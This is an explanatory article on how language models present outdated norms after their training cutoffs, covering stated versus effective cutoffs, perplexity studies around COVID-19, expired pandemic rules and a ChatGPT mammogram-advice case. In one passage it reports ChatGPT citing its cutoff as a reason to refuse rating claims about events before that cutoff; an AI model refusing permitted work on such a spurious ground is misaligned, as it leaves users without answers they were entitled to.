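# Language models and norms that changed after their training, from COVID-19 to the Dobbs decision

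## Training cutoffs and what makes an answer outdated

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing (web pages, books, news articles) that its developer gathers up to a certain date. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants run on such models. People ask them about facts and also about norms, the shared standards of what one should or may do, such as whether to wear a mask on a train, whether abortion is legal in Texas, or whether a student may hand in an essay that a chatbot helped write. Custom, law and professional bodies set these norms and sometimes change them. A model whose training text predates a change may still give the old norm as the current one.

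A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data includes little or no text. Developers define this date in different ways, and testers often find a different date from the stated one.

### How a model comes by its picture of the world

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the collected text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers each time so that it would predict that text slightly better. Over trillions of words, those numbers come to encode grammar, style and a good deal of what the text says about the world. In post-training, the developer then shapes the model into a usable assistant. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, describes both stages for each of its recent models in its Transparency Hub.

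Ordinary pretraining attaches no date to a sentence, so if a web page from 2012 contradicts one from 2021, nothing marks the later one as the correction. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested models on 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions whose right answer depends on the year, such as the club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for (Real Madrid in 2012, Juventus in 2019). A model they trained on undated news from 2010 to 2018 scored 28.1 out of 100 on questions about those years and 19.8 on questions about 2019 and 2020. Putting the year in front of each training text raised the scores only slightly, to 29.6 and 22.2, and the drop after the last year of training remained.

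Many of a model's abilities do not become outdated in this way. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) tested models on four tasks whose correct answers do not change over time, including spotting names in tweets and judging whether a product review is favourable. Pretrained models did not necessarily get worse at these tasks as the test material grew newer. Agarwal and Nenkova deliberately left out questions whose answers depend on when someone asks, such as who runs a given company. Questions about norms are also of this kind.

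### Stated and effective cutoffs

Most developers publish a single training cutoff date. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists 1 September 2021 for that model, a descendant of the one behind the first ChatGPT, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 30 April 2026. These dates don't show how much of the training text covers the final months.

For a while, Anthropic published two cutoff dates side by side. In the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the training data cutoff marks the full date range of the training text, and the reliable knowledge cutoff marks the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025. A 2026 edition lists January 2026 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same date for both cutoffs for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's public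 help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, says Sonnet 4.6 was trained on data up until August 2025, which is its reliable knowledge cutoff, but gives the training data cutoff for Opus 4.6, so a user comparing the two models there would be comparing two different kinds of date.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff. The effective cutoff is defined separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. In the paper's example, a layperson asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the model's version of the tax code is effectively that of 2022.

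To find the effective cutoff they took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages, collected each page as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the version with the lowest perplexity is the one closest to what the model trained on. After dropping the most extreme 2.5% of values at either end, they averaged the rest for each month *m* to get *p(m)*, and rescaled the result:

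*r(m) = (p(m) − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)*

The effective cutoff is the month in which *r(m)* reaches zero. This low point is not always sharp, so they advise treating it as a period of time.

For models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the low point fell in March 2020, matching the date of that copy. RedPajama, another open model, trained on text that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet its low point fell in mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training text and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia pages were versions from before 2023. Most had come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers rely on heavily. A 2023 crawl still picks up copies of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016. The filters developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ only in spacing or a few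 footnote numbers, so an old version can appear in the text several times and the current one only once. The Pile's developers had deliberately included their up-to-date Wikipedia copy three times. In a version of the Pile without those repeats, the effective cutoff was earlier.

This evidence is strong for the models it covers because their training text could be inspected, but those models are all open ones and are now old. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a method that also works on commercial models. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have predicted, roughly seven for each week from 2021 to 2025, scored the replies from 0 to 2, and searched for points where the average score dropped abruptly.

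Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, averaged 1.67 until its stated cutoff of November 2024, and its scores fell steeply soon after. The dates for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, disagreed. Pęzik and colleagues give its stated cutoff as July 2024, but its scores broke in September 2023, and the model answered September 2021 when they asked for its cutoff. It averaged only 0.72 even before the break, so its coverage was thin throughout. After the break, it declined to answer only 32% of the time and guessed the rest of the time.

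Claude Sonnet 4 had two breaks, a mild one in February 2023 (from 1.25 to 0.93) and a near-total one in December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the mild break may separate an initial round of pretraining from later, more selective additions. That may be right, but at least eleven models from nine different developers have a break in the same week of February 2023. The developers may share a source that has less material after that point. The questions may also get harder there, which would mean that the test, not the models' training, caused some of these early breaks.

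### Outdated answers and three things that resemble them

An answer is outdated if it presents as current a norm that used to apply in the place the user is asking about but has since been replaced. Showing that an answer is outdated requires knowing the place, the old rule, the date the new rule replaced it, and the date of the answer.

In the invented seaside town of Port Ellery, the council banned dogs from the beach every summer until April 2024 and has since allowed them on a lead. In July 2025 a visitor asks an assistant whether she may bring her dog. The answer "No, the beach is closed to dogs in summer" is outdated because it was true until fifteen months before she asked.

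If the model tells her that she needs a numbered tag from the harbour office, and Port Ellery has never issued such tags, the answer is fabricated, and newer training text would not necessarily stop the model from inventing rules. If it tells her that dogs may come before nine in the morning, which is the current rule in the next town along the coast, it has applied a correct rule in the wrong jurisdiction. If she asks whether it is rude to let the dog swim near bathers and the model says yes, it presents a disputed matter as a settled norm. Port Ellery's residents have argued about this for years without settling it, so the answer does not come from an old rule.

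Real cases are harder to classify as outdated or not. Pęzik and colleagues report indirectly asking Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether blood lead levels of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers call for intervention. The model relied on higher, less protective thresholds from the American workplace regulator and expressed no doubt. The researchers class the reply as outdated because the European Union adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. But a new European limit does not replace an American one. For a factory in Poland, the reply applies another jurisdiction's rule. It is outdated only if the model would have given an old European limit when asked about Europe, and the researchers do not report testing that.

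### Seven kinds of change

The way a norm changes decides whether there is any date against which to check an answer. Seven kinds of change have each produced a case with some evidence behind it:

- A norm that did not yet exist: pandemic etiquette, for models whose text ended before 2020.
- A norm that expired: pandemic rules that governments later dropped.
- A norm that a court reversed on a known day: the American constitutional right to abortion.
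- A norm that experts revised: clinical guidelines, the advice that professional bodies issue to clinicians.
- A norm that moved with no date: the etiquette of remote and hybrid work.
- A norm still in dispute: what corporate diversity programmes may do after the 2023 ruling on race in university admissions.
- A norm that arose in response to the models: rules on using and disclosing AI-generated work.

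### The main events and the main models

The table below lists four events and ten models in date order, with each model placed at its stated cutoff. Every event below a model happened after its training text ended. The dates for GPT-3.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from the developers' pages above. The date for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from the autumn 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview*, which lists June 2026 for the whole range. The date for GPT-3 is the one OpenAI used to list for its original models. The other dates are developers' statements collected by Pęzik and colleagues, and the last column gives the final break they found in each model's scores.

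| Date | Event, or model with this stated cutoff | Model's public launch | Final break in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | – |
| 11 March 2020 | World Health Organization calls COVID-19 a pandemic | | |
| September 2021 | GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | April 2022 |
| 24 June 2022 | US Supreme Court decides *Dobbs* | | |
| May 2023 | World Health Organization and United States end their COVID-19 emergencies | | |
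| 29 June 2023 | US Supreme Court rules against race-conscious university admissions | | |
| August 2023 | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | January 2023 |
| October 2023 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | October 2023 |
| December 2023 | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | July 2024 | March 2023 |
| June 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | December 2024 | June 2024 |
| November 2024 | Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | December 2024 |
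| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | – |
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | – |

GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT were each released after an event too recent to be in their training data. The stated cutoffs of all the later models fall after all four events. The testing column makes that coverage less certain for two small models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores dropped on news from some point before May 2023. Both mostly declined to answer questions about news after that point (97% and 81% of the time), which is a different failure from reciting the old rule. However, a question about manners or law may not look like a question about recent news, and the test included none phrased that way.

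The first ChatGPT shows how long outdated training text can stay in use. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the federal constitutional right to abortion, was decided on 24 June 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT 159 days later, on 30 November, with a model whose training text ended in September 2021. Even the later break that Pęzik and colleagues found in a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 falls two months before the ruling. OpenAI advised developers to move to a newer model from July 2024 but kept selling them GPT-3.5 Turbo. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a third-party guide that deserves some caution, puts the final shutdown later than 24 September 2026. If so, a program could still draw answers from pre-*Dobbs* text four years and three months after the decision, though how many people asked the model about abortion in that time is unknown.

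The free version of ChatGPT warned early users about its training cutoff, but the warnings did not prevent errors. Abels (2023), in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, tested it on 40 claims in May 2023 for PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Its data ended in September 2021, so it did not cover the death of Queen Elizabeth II or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Almost every reply mentioned the cutoff. Even so, ChatGPT confused a new bill from Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, with an old one, and misjudged a claim about the RESTRICT Act, a bill too recent to be in its training data. It sometimes gave the cutoff as a reason for refusing to rate claims about events before September 2021. It also missed a decade-old ban on whole milk in schools, an error the cutoff does not explain.

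### Assistants in late 2026

A closed-book answer is one that a model produces from training alone, with no web search or supplied documents. A search-enabled answer is one for which the system could look up current pages. Abels noted in 2023 that Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing could already search, and as of late 2026 most consumer assistants can.

Much of the use of these models happens through other programs, such as customer-service bots and office software, that send requests to a model through its developer's API. Search is optional there. OpenAI charges for each search call, and Anthropic notes that an organisation's administrator can disable web search. If a program's builder has not added search or supplied documents, the model answers from its training alone. Neither company's developer pages give the share of requests that run this way, so the claim that such answers remain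 common is an inference from how the companies build and price the service.

Old models also stay available longer to outside programs. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but outside programs could still use it. A thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum gives 14 January 2027 as the date that access will end, when the model's training text will be more than three years old.

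Developers still test how well models answer questions without looking anything up. On Anthropic's test of factual questions on 41 subjects, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor but also slightly more wrong ones. A model with search can still give outdated answers. Pęzik and colleagues point out that it may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date, or may retrieve only part of what it needs. A question about last night's election result will probably trigger a search, but a question about whether to shake hands at a job interview may not.

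## Models trained before 2020 and the norms of the pandemic

Between March and the summer of 2020, people in much of the world stopped shaking hands, kept a metre or two apart in queues, stayed home with coughs they would once have taken to work, and began to wear masks in shops and on trains. Office staff who could work from home did so, which brought its own etiquette. Tweets from the period record the change. Sosea, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Emotion analysis and detection during COVID-19*, sampled tweets from January 2020 to June 2021 and sorted their main topics by quarter. In the first quarter of 2020 the leading words included "china", "outbreak" and "virus". "Lockdown" joined them in the second quarter, and hashtags such as #stayhome and #wearamask were common enough for the researchers to link them to particular emotions.

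Doctors had long told people to stay home when ill, and many people in parts of East Asia wore masks in flu season well before the pandemic. But within weeks in 2020, ignoring this advice became rude and, in many places, illegal.

The language models in use in spring 2020 had been trained on older text. Google had released BERT in 2018, and Facebook had released RoBERTa in 2019. Both fill in missing words and are used mainly to sort and label text. OpenAI's GPT-2, which continues a given text, also dated from 2019. GPT-3 followed in June 2020, but the web pages in its training data dated from 2016 to 2019, according to *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021). *TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) notes that the original BERT and RoBERTa would barely recognise "COVID-19" or "lockdown".

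Models trained before 2020 had no exposure to the pandemic's new norms. Their training text included plenty of advice on the firm handshake but none on declining one because of a coronavirus, so GPT-3 would probably have given an outdated answer to someone who asked in June 2020 how to greet an interviewer. This is an inference from the dates. The direct evidence is narrower and mostly concerns how well models predict words that came into use after their training.

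### Perplexity, with an example

Perplexity is the usual measure here. A model works through a text piece by piece and gives each piece a probability before seeing it. Suppose it gives the three words of a phrase the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is the typical probability per word. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, which means that on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

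Now add a fourth word, "mask", to which the model gives a probability of only 1/1,024. The product falls to 1/65,536, its fourth root is 1/16, and the perplexity is 16. One unexpected word in four has quadrupled the score. For a text of *t* words, where *p(xᵢ)* is the probability that the model gives to word number *i*, the general formula is:

*perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ) )*

Perplexity is based on an average over all the words in a text, so a single new word hardly changes it in a long article. A model may therefore have a respectable perplexity on this year's news while predicting the few new words in it very badly, which is why researchers score those words separately.

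### Testing old models on later news

Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind tested a model on text newer than its training data before most developers treated the age of training text as a problem. They trained it on news articles published up to September 2017 and set aside articles from the last three months of that year for tuning. They then measured its perplexity on 24,000 articles from 2018 and 2019, a thousand from each month.

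Some months have longer articles, which raises perplexity regardless of the model's age. A second model, with the same design and the same amount of training text, controls for this. Its training text includes articles from 2018 and 2019, but not the test articles. Any difference in perplexity between the two models then comes from the age of their training text.

On a public news collection, the older model had a perplexity of 22.45 and the comparison model 21.11, a gap of about 6%. The gap was 16% on a larger news collection and about 8% on summaries of scientific papers, and it grew as the test articles moved further from 2017. Making the model 60% larger lowered perplexity overall but did not slow the decline in performance. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on newer text outperformed the larger one trained on older text.

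They then picked out what they called emerging new words, which appeared at least 50 times in the test articles and were either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. The 287 words had 87,636 mentions and included "Ardern", after the New Zealand prime minister who took office in late 2017, and "Novichok", the nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. The first column of figures below gives the older model's perplexity on these words.

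| Words scored | Older model | Older model with continual updating |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 22.45 | 22.17 |
| All emerging new words | 109.73 | 66.26 |
| First mention in an article | 694.95 | 357.40 |
| Second mention, first still in memory | 75.95 | 44.21 |
| Second mention, first out of memory | 2,719.25 | 1,430.34 |

The model's memory here is the preceding text that it can use to predict the next word. If an article mentioned Novichok a few paragraphs back, the perplexity of the second mention is about nine times lower than that of the first. The model copies the word from the earlier text, and its parameters do not change. Once the first mention drops out of memory, perplexity is even higher than for a first mention, perhaps because a word that returns only after a long gap tends to be marginal to the article.

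This suggests a way round the missing text on new norms. A model from 2019 could not produce "social distancing guidance" from nothing, but it might use the guidance well if someone pasted it into the conversation. The perplexity figures alone can't settle this, because copying a word is much easier than applying a rule. A second experiment comes closer. Lazaridou and colleagues gave two models news articles from 2009 and 10,000 questions whose answers were passages in those articles. One model's training text ended in 2008 and the other's in 2009. Both scored 0.47 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and surplus words.

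The result was very different when the models had no documents to read. They were asked 438 questions about who held a government post in a given country and month of 2019, and the earlier a model's training text ended, the fewer it got right. By analogy, a model trained before the pandemic could probably have found the current advice in a document it was given, but would have had no way to produce that advice without one.

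One remedy, shown in the right-hand column of the table, was to train the model for a few more steps on each batch of new articles as it arrived. This cut perplexity on emerging words by about 40%, but average perplexity over all words barely changed. The model also got worse on older text as it trained on the new articles.

These tests stop at the end of 2019, so they don't cover the pandemic. Lazaridou and colleagues use "COVID-19" as an example of a word that had a probability of zero until late that year. The older model's performance declined faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics, which would normally include manners. This suggests that etiquette ordinarily changes slowly enough for an old model to remain usable after two years, and that the pandemic was unusual.

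### A separate model for each year

Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) later tested the pandemic vocabulary itself in *Time Machine GPT*. They built twelve models, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, and trained each only on text that existed by the end of its year. They wanted models with no knowledge of the future, for people who test forecasting methods on past data. The usual shortcut had been to train a modern model further on old text, in the hope that it would resemble a model of that period.

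Each of the twelve models is the size of the smallest GPT-2 and was trained on 2.5 billion tokens, the word pieces that models read. About 60% came from news and 40% from Wikipedia, with each page reconstructed as it stood on 31 December. The news came from the five years before the cutoff, with recent articles more likely to be included. Since the models were all built the same way, they differ mainly in what had happened in the world by each one's cutoff.

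Drinkall and colleagues then measured the perplexity of "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" without any surrounding text. It was very high in the models up to 2019 and very low in the models from 2020 on. For comparison, they trained their 2022 model further on text from each earlier year. The two words had much lower perplexity in these backdated models, even for years well before the pandemic, because the original training still affected them.

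General tests did not show this divide. The 2019 model, which had no text about the pandemic in its training data, averaged 48.66 over five standard benchmarks, and the 2020 model averaged 48.65. But these benchmarks were poor at distinguishing between models this small. On three of them the models did little better than guessing, and on a fourth all twelve got the same score.

*Mind the Gap* and *Time Machine GPT* measure how well models predict words, not what advice they give. A low perplexity for "COVID-19" means that the word was common in the training text, but it doesn't show whether the model would recommend keeping two metres apart. A model with a very high perplexity for the word could still give sound advice about flu that happened to apply to COVID-19.

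### Forgetting to bring a mask

Loureiro and colleagues tested something a little closer to a habit. They trained a version of RoBERTa on about 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, then trained it further every three months on 4.2 million new ones. To see what had changed, they gave each version the sentence "I keep forgetting to bring a ___" and listed the three words it ranked most likely.

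| Tweets up to the end of | Most likely word | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | bag | purse | charger |
| June 2020 | mask | bag | purse |
| September 2020 | mask | bag | purse |
| December 2020 | bag | purse | charger |
| March 2021 | purse | charger | bag |
| June 2021 | bag | charger | lighter |

Three months of tweets were enough to make "mask" the top prediction, although they made up less than 5% of the model's Twitter training data. It dropped from the top at the end of 2020, when masks were still compulsory in many places. The ranking reflects what people tweeted about forgetting, and by that winter they had perhaps stopped tweeting about forgotten masks. A model's predictions can therefore stop reflecting a norm that is still in force. Predictions for another test sentence, "So glad I'm ___ vaccinated", changed more slowly. The top prediction was "not" throughout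 2020 and became "fully" in the second quarter of 2021.

These are single sentences picked to illustrate the method, and the table shows ranks but not the margins between them. Loureiro and colleagues found that a model's perplexity on tweets in general rose by almost 10% a year after its last update.

### What GPT-2 wrote about masks, and the gap around GPT-3

Among these studies, the only published case of a pre-2020 model writing about a pandemic norm comes from an IBM project on automated debating. In *The workweek is the best time to start a family*, Gretz, Bilu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 55,000 claims from newspaper articles so that it would produce short arguments on any given topic. While sheltering at home, they tried two topics that GPT-2's original training text could hardly have covered and generated 20 claims on each.

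Of the model's 20 claims on "Coronavirus face masks should be mandatory", 12 were coherent and relevant, including "the use of face masks is the best way to keep people safe". The irrelevant ones were about Ebola, diarrhoea and mosquito bites. Only 4 of the 20 claims on whether to subsidise the development of COVID-19 drugs made sense. Many of the rest were about HIV or the opioid crisis, and one was that artificial sweeteners in food should be a crime. Crowd workers had accepted about 73% of the model's claims on ordinary debate topics as plausible and as taking a side, though with 20 claims per topic the comparison is rough.

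Gretz and colleagues suggest that the model did better on masks because people had discussed them in connection with earlier diseases. That seems right, and it means that older training data can partly cover a new topic. The model could apply what it had learned about masks and illness to the pandemic. The prompt also helped, since the researchers' system put the first sentence of a relevant Wikipedia article before each topic. One of the good claims on drug development mentioned a "COVID-19 vaccine", a phrase whose two parts appeared only separately in the prompt.

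The model generated these claims as debate arguments about a proposal the researchers had already written, so the output can't show whether the model would have mentioned masks unprompted to someone planning a train journey.

Other researchers worked around the gap by retraining models. In June 2020, Oniani and Wang, in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Language Models on Automatic Question-Answering for COVID-19*, trained GPT-2 further on coronavirus research papers before asking it questions. *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models* (2021) describes three versions of GPT-2, each trained further on a different set of pandemic tweets, and explains that the newer GPT-3 was not used because it did not allow retraining on new data. The retrained models had learned about the pandemic. One of them completed a sentence about the incubation period with a plausible "12-14 days".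 But answers from a model retrained on pandemic tweets don't show what it would have produced without that training.

This may partly explain why there is so little evidence. People who wanted answers about the virus had good reason to fix the model first. None of these studies quotes anything GPT-3 itself wrote about masks, handshakes or staying home, and none tests Delphi, an Allen Institute for AI system that went online in 2021 and gave moral judgments on everyday behaviour. Transcripts may survive elsewhere, since GPT-3 had users throughout the pandemic and some of them must have asked about these norms. But the claim that an old model gave anyone outdated pandemic etiquette still rests on inference, and these studies document no harm from it.

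### Moderation tools and abuse of Asian people

The norm against racist abuse did not change in 2020, but people began to break it in ways that older tools for detecting abusive posts had not been trained on. "Wuflu" was a new word, and "China virus" combined two ordinary ones. *Stop Asian Hate!* (Nghiem and Morstatter, 2021) cites a study in which tweets with the hashtag #chinesevirus were more than twice as likely as those with #covid19 to carry anti-Asian sentiment.

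Nghiem and Morstatter tested Perspective, a Google service that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, insulting or threatening. They drew 3,000 tweets about the pandemic from July to December 2020, 500 a month, using lists of old and new slurs and hostile phrases to make sure the sample contained enough abuse. Three paid annotators labelled each tweet, and a majority marked 239 tweets as hate speech, 382 as abusive and 88 as very aggressive.

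Perspective missed much of what the annotators had marked, even though the researchers flagged tweets at a score of 0.5, below its recommended threshold of 0.7. It caught abusive tweets more often than hateful ones. It rated only about 12% of the very aggressive tweets (ten or eleven of 88) as threats, but this doesn't necessarily mean it missed threats, since a tweet can be very aggressive without threatening anybody.

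Nghiem and Morstatter suggest that Perspective "may not yet capture COVID-related societal and linguistic concepts", but this is a guess. They give no date for its training text, so it may not have been a pre-2020 system, and they did not test it on abuse from before the pandemic for comparison. Perspective may have been just as poor at spotting the older slurs that also appeared in their sample. The annotators also often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any tool could match them.

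A few thousand newly labelled tweets were enough to produce usable classifiers for the pandemic's new language, although people had to notice that language and label examples first. Nghiem and Morstatter took RoBERTa, which predates the virus, and trained it further on about 2,400 of their labelled tweets. On the remaining 559, it scored an average F1 of 0.84 at telling whether a tweet was aimed at Asian people, and 0.62 at the harder job of separating normal, abusive and hateful tweets. In *Racism is a Virus*, He, Ziems and colleagues (2020) labelled 3,355 tweets by hand and built a classifier that reached an average F1 of 0.832 at recognising hate and the replies that opposed it. They then used it to study more than 206 million tweets.

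Further training on pandemic text made little difference to some tasks. Sosea and colleagues tested how well models could recognise emotions in 2,847 pandemic tweets after learning the task from general Reddit comments. The original BERT scored an average F1 of 0.635, and a version trained on 97 million tweets about COVID-19 scored 0.644, a real but tiny gain. The choice of training examples mattered far more, since BERT scored only 0.433 when it learned the task from tweets about hurricanes. The small gain from pandemic text fits what Agarwal and Nenkova found on tasks whose right answers stay the same over time, although the newest tweets in their tests were from 2019. Recognising anger in a tweet about masks takes little knowledge of masks, but advising someone whether to wear one requires knowing the rule in force that week.

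## Models trained at the height of the pandemic and rules that were later dropped

OpenAI's training text for the first ChatGPT stopped in September 2021. By then the web held a year and a half of writing about masks, distancing, tests and isolation. Unlike GPT-2, a model trained on that text had plenty of material on the pandemic's rules, but it had almost nothing on how they ended.

Many of these rules were temporary, meaning they held until a set date or for as long as some condition lasted. The American public health emergency, for example, expired after 90 days unless the health secretary renewed it. A standing rule, such as a speed limit, holds until somebody changes it. An assistant that repeats an emergency rule years later without indicating that it was temporary treats it as a standing rule.

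### What ended, and when

The table covers changes in the United States, whose advice features in the best documented case. Most came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The last column gives the position at the first ChatGPT's training cutoff.

| Date | What changed | Position in September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2021 | CDC cuts isolation after a positive test to five days | Ten days |
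| 25 February 2022 | CDC limits its general advice on indoor masks to areas with high COVID-19 levels | Masks indoors, vaccinated or not, wherever the virus was spreading widely |
| 18 April 2022 | A federal judge strikes down the mask rule on public transport | Masks compulsory on planes, trains and buses |
| 12 June 2022 | CDC stops requiring a negative test before flights to the United States | Test required within three days of departure |
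| 11 August 2022 | CDC drops its advice to quarantine after exposure and to keep six feet apart | Both still advised for unvaccinated people |
| 5 May 2023 | World Health Organization ends its global emergency | In force since January 2020 |
| 11 May 2023 | The US public health emergency expires | In force since January 2020 |
| 1 March 2024 | CDC drops the five-day isolation period | Ten days |

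The last change came in a press release, CDC (2024), that put COVID-19, flu and RSV, another common respiratory virus, under one set of recommendations. According to Sacramento County's *CDC Updates Respiratory Virus Guidance*, people could return to normal activities once their symptoms had been improving for 24 hours and any fever had gone without medicine. CBS News' *CDC shortens 5-day COVID isolation, updates guidance on masks and testing* (2024) reported that the CDC made the change because hospitalisations and deaths had fallen. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In new recommendations, the CDC says COVID patients can end isolation* (2024) notes that the agency still encouraged people to wear a mask and keep their distance for at least five days afterwards.

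Isolation advice changed twice, and a model's training cutoff affects which outdated version it is likely to give. A model whose training text stops in September 2021 would probably say ten days, which was already eleven months out of date when ChatGPT launched. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B have stated cutoffs in the second half of 2023 and came out between March and July 2024, just after the five-day period ended. If they answered from training alone, they would probably have said five days, which was already outdated when they were released. Both predictions are inferences from the dates.

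Other countries dropped their rules at different times. England, for instance, ended its legal duty to isolate in February 2022, two years before the CDC dropped its advice to isolate for five days.

### ChatGPT and the mammogram

The clearest published example concerns breast screening. In February 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland School of Medicine asked ChatGPT 25 questions about breast cancer prevention and screening, each three times because its replies vary. *Radiology* published the results on 4 April. *ChatGPT Could Help Answer Health Questions, Per Study*, from the University of Maryland School of Medicine, reports that three radiologists who specialise in mammography judged the replies to 22 questions appropriate. The replies to two others, about breast cancer risk and where to get a mammogram, varied too much between attempts.

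The remaining question was about planning a mammogram around a COVID-19 vaccination. The radiologists marked ChatGPT's response as inappropriate because it was based on advice to wait four to six weeks after the injection, which American breast radiologists had dropped in February 2022. Paul Yi, the study's corresponding author, called it "outdated" in *Is ChatGPT appropriate for breast radiology?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Neither account quotes the reply or reports how many of the three attempts contained the old advice.

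The researchers based their questions on a standard breast-imaging manual and their own clinical experience. The radiologists then used clinical judgment to grade each set of three replies, both as material for a hospital website and as a chatbot's answer to a patient. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, Yi and colleagues acknowledged that such grading is subjective and that the results apply only to the version of ChatGPT available that February.

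One of the 25 answers was outdated, but 4% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT repeated expired rules, because most of the questions had answers that rarely change, such as the symptoms of breast cancer. Estimating that rate would require asking about many rules that had ended, and this study included only one. The study is useful for its detail, because both the old advice and its replacement are preserved in writing.

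### Where the old advice came from

A COVID-19 vaccination can make lymph nodes in the armpit swell on the side of the injection. Swollen nodes there can also be a sign of cancer, and before the pandemic they appeared on only 2 to 4 in every 10,000 otherwise normal screening mammograms. In early 2021, as large numbers of Americans began to get vaccinated, radiologists expected many false alarms.

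The Society of Breast Imaging, an American professional body, responded with a short document by Grimm, Destounis and colleagues, *SBI Recommendations for the Management of Axillary Adenopathy*. They cited Moderna's vaccine trial, in which 16% of people had swollen or tender armpits after the second dose, against 4.3% of those given a placebo. They suggested that, "if possible, and when it does not unduly delay care", women consider having a screening mammogram before the first dose or four to six weeks after the second.

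*COVID Vaccines and Mammograms* (Fischer) reports that the leading American network of cancer centres also recommended waiting four to six weeks if this did not interfere with care. According to *COVID-19 Vaccine-Associated Lymphadenopathy in Breast Imaging Recipients* (Aleman, Rauch and colleagues, 2022), a panel from three large cancer centres preferred six weeks after the final dose. All of this advice was on the web well before ChatGPT's training data ended.

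A year later the society stopped recommending any delay in screening for women of average risk without symptoms. *Revised SBI Recommendations for the Management of Axillary Adenopathy* (Grimm, Srini et al., 2022) described the first version, which Grimm had also co-written, as deliberately cautious guidance written in an "information vacuum". Newer studies had found swollen nodes on scans as late as 71 days after vaccination, and some reports described swelling that lasted up to 43 weeks, so waiting four to six weeks would not reliably avoid the problem. Many women had also missed screening in 2020 and not caught up, and modelling studies predicted more illness and death as a result.

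### Whose rule counts?

Whether an answer is outdated depends on where the user lives. For a woman in Baltimore in February 2023, ChatGPT's advice was a year out of date because the society had revised its guidance. It is harder to say whether the advice was outdated for women elsewhere.

The European Society of Breast Imaging had gone further than the Americans in August 2021. *Axillary lymphadenopathy at the time of COVID-19 vaccination* (Schiaffino, Pinker and colleagues, 2021) recommended breast examinations before the first dose or at least twelve weeks after the last. The society did not withdraw that advice until 19 July 2023, five months after the Maryland researchers had run their questions, when it was revised in *European Society of Breast Imaging (EUSOBI) guidelines* (Schiaffino, Pinker and colleagues, 2023). The revision reads: "Breast examinations should not be delayed because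 of COVID-19 vaccination." Canadian advice until 12 July 2023 was to schedule screening six weeks after vaccination, according to *Revised Recommendations for the Management of Axillary Adenopathy* (2023), a joint statement by the country's radiologists and breast imaging specialists.

| Where the woman lives | Professional advice in February 2023 | "Wait four to six weeks" would be |
|---|---|---|
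| United States | No delay, since February 2022 | Outdated |
| Canada | Six weeks after vaccination | Roughly right |
| Europe | Before the first dose, or twelve weeks after the last | Right to wait, but with an American interval |

The European society never advised waiting four to six weeks, so a model that gives a European patient that advice is repeating another region's rule rather than an outdated one. A woman in Milan who followed it might have been screened at least six weeks earlier than the society advised, though the society dropped its own wait a few months later.

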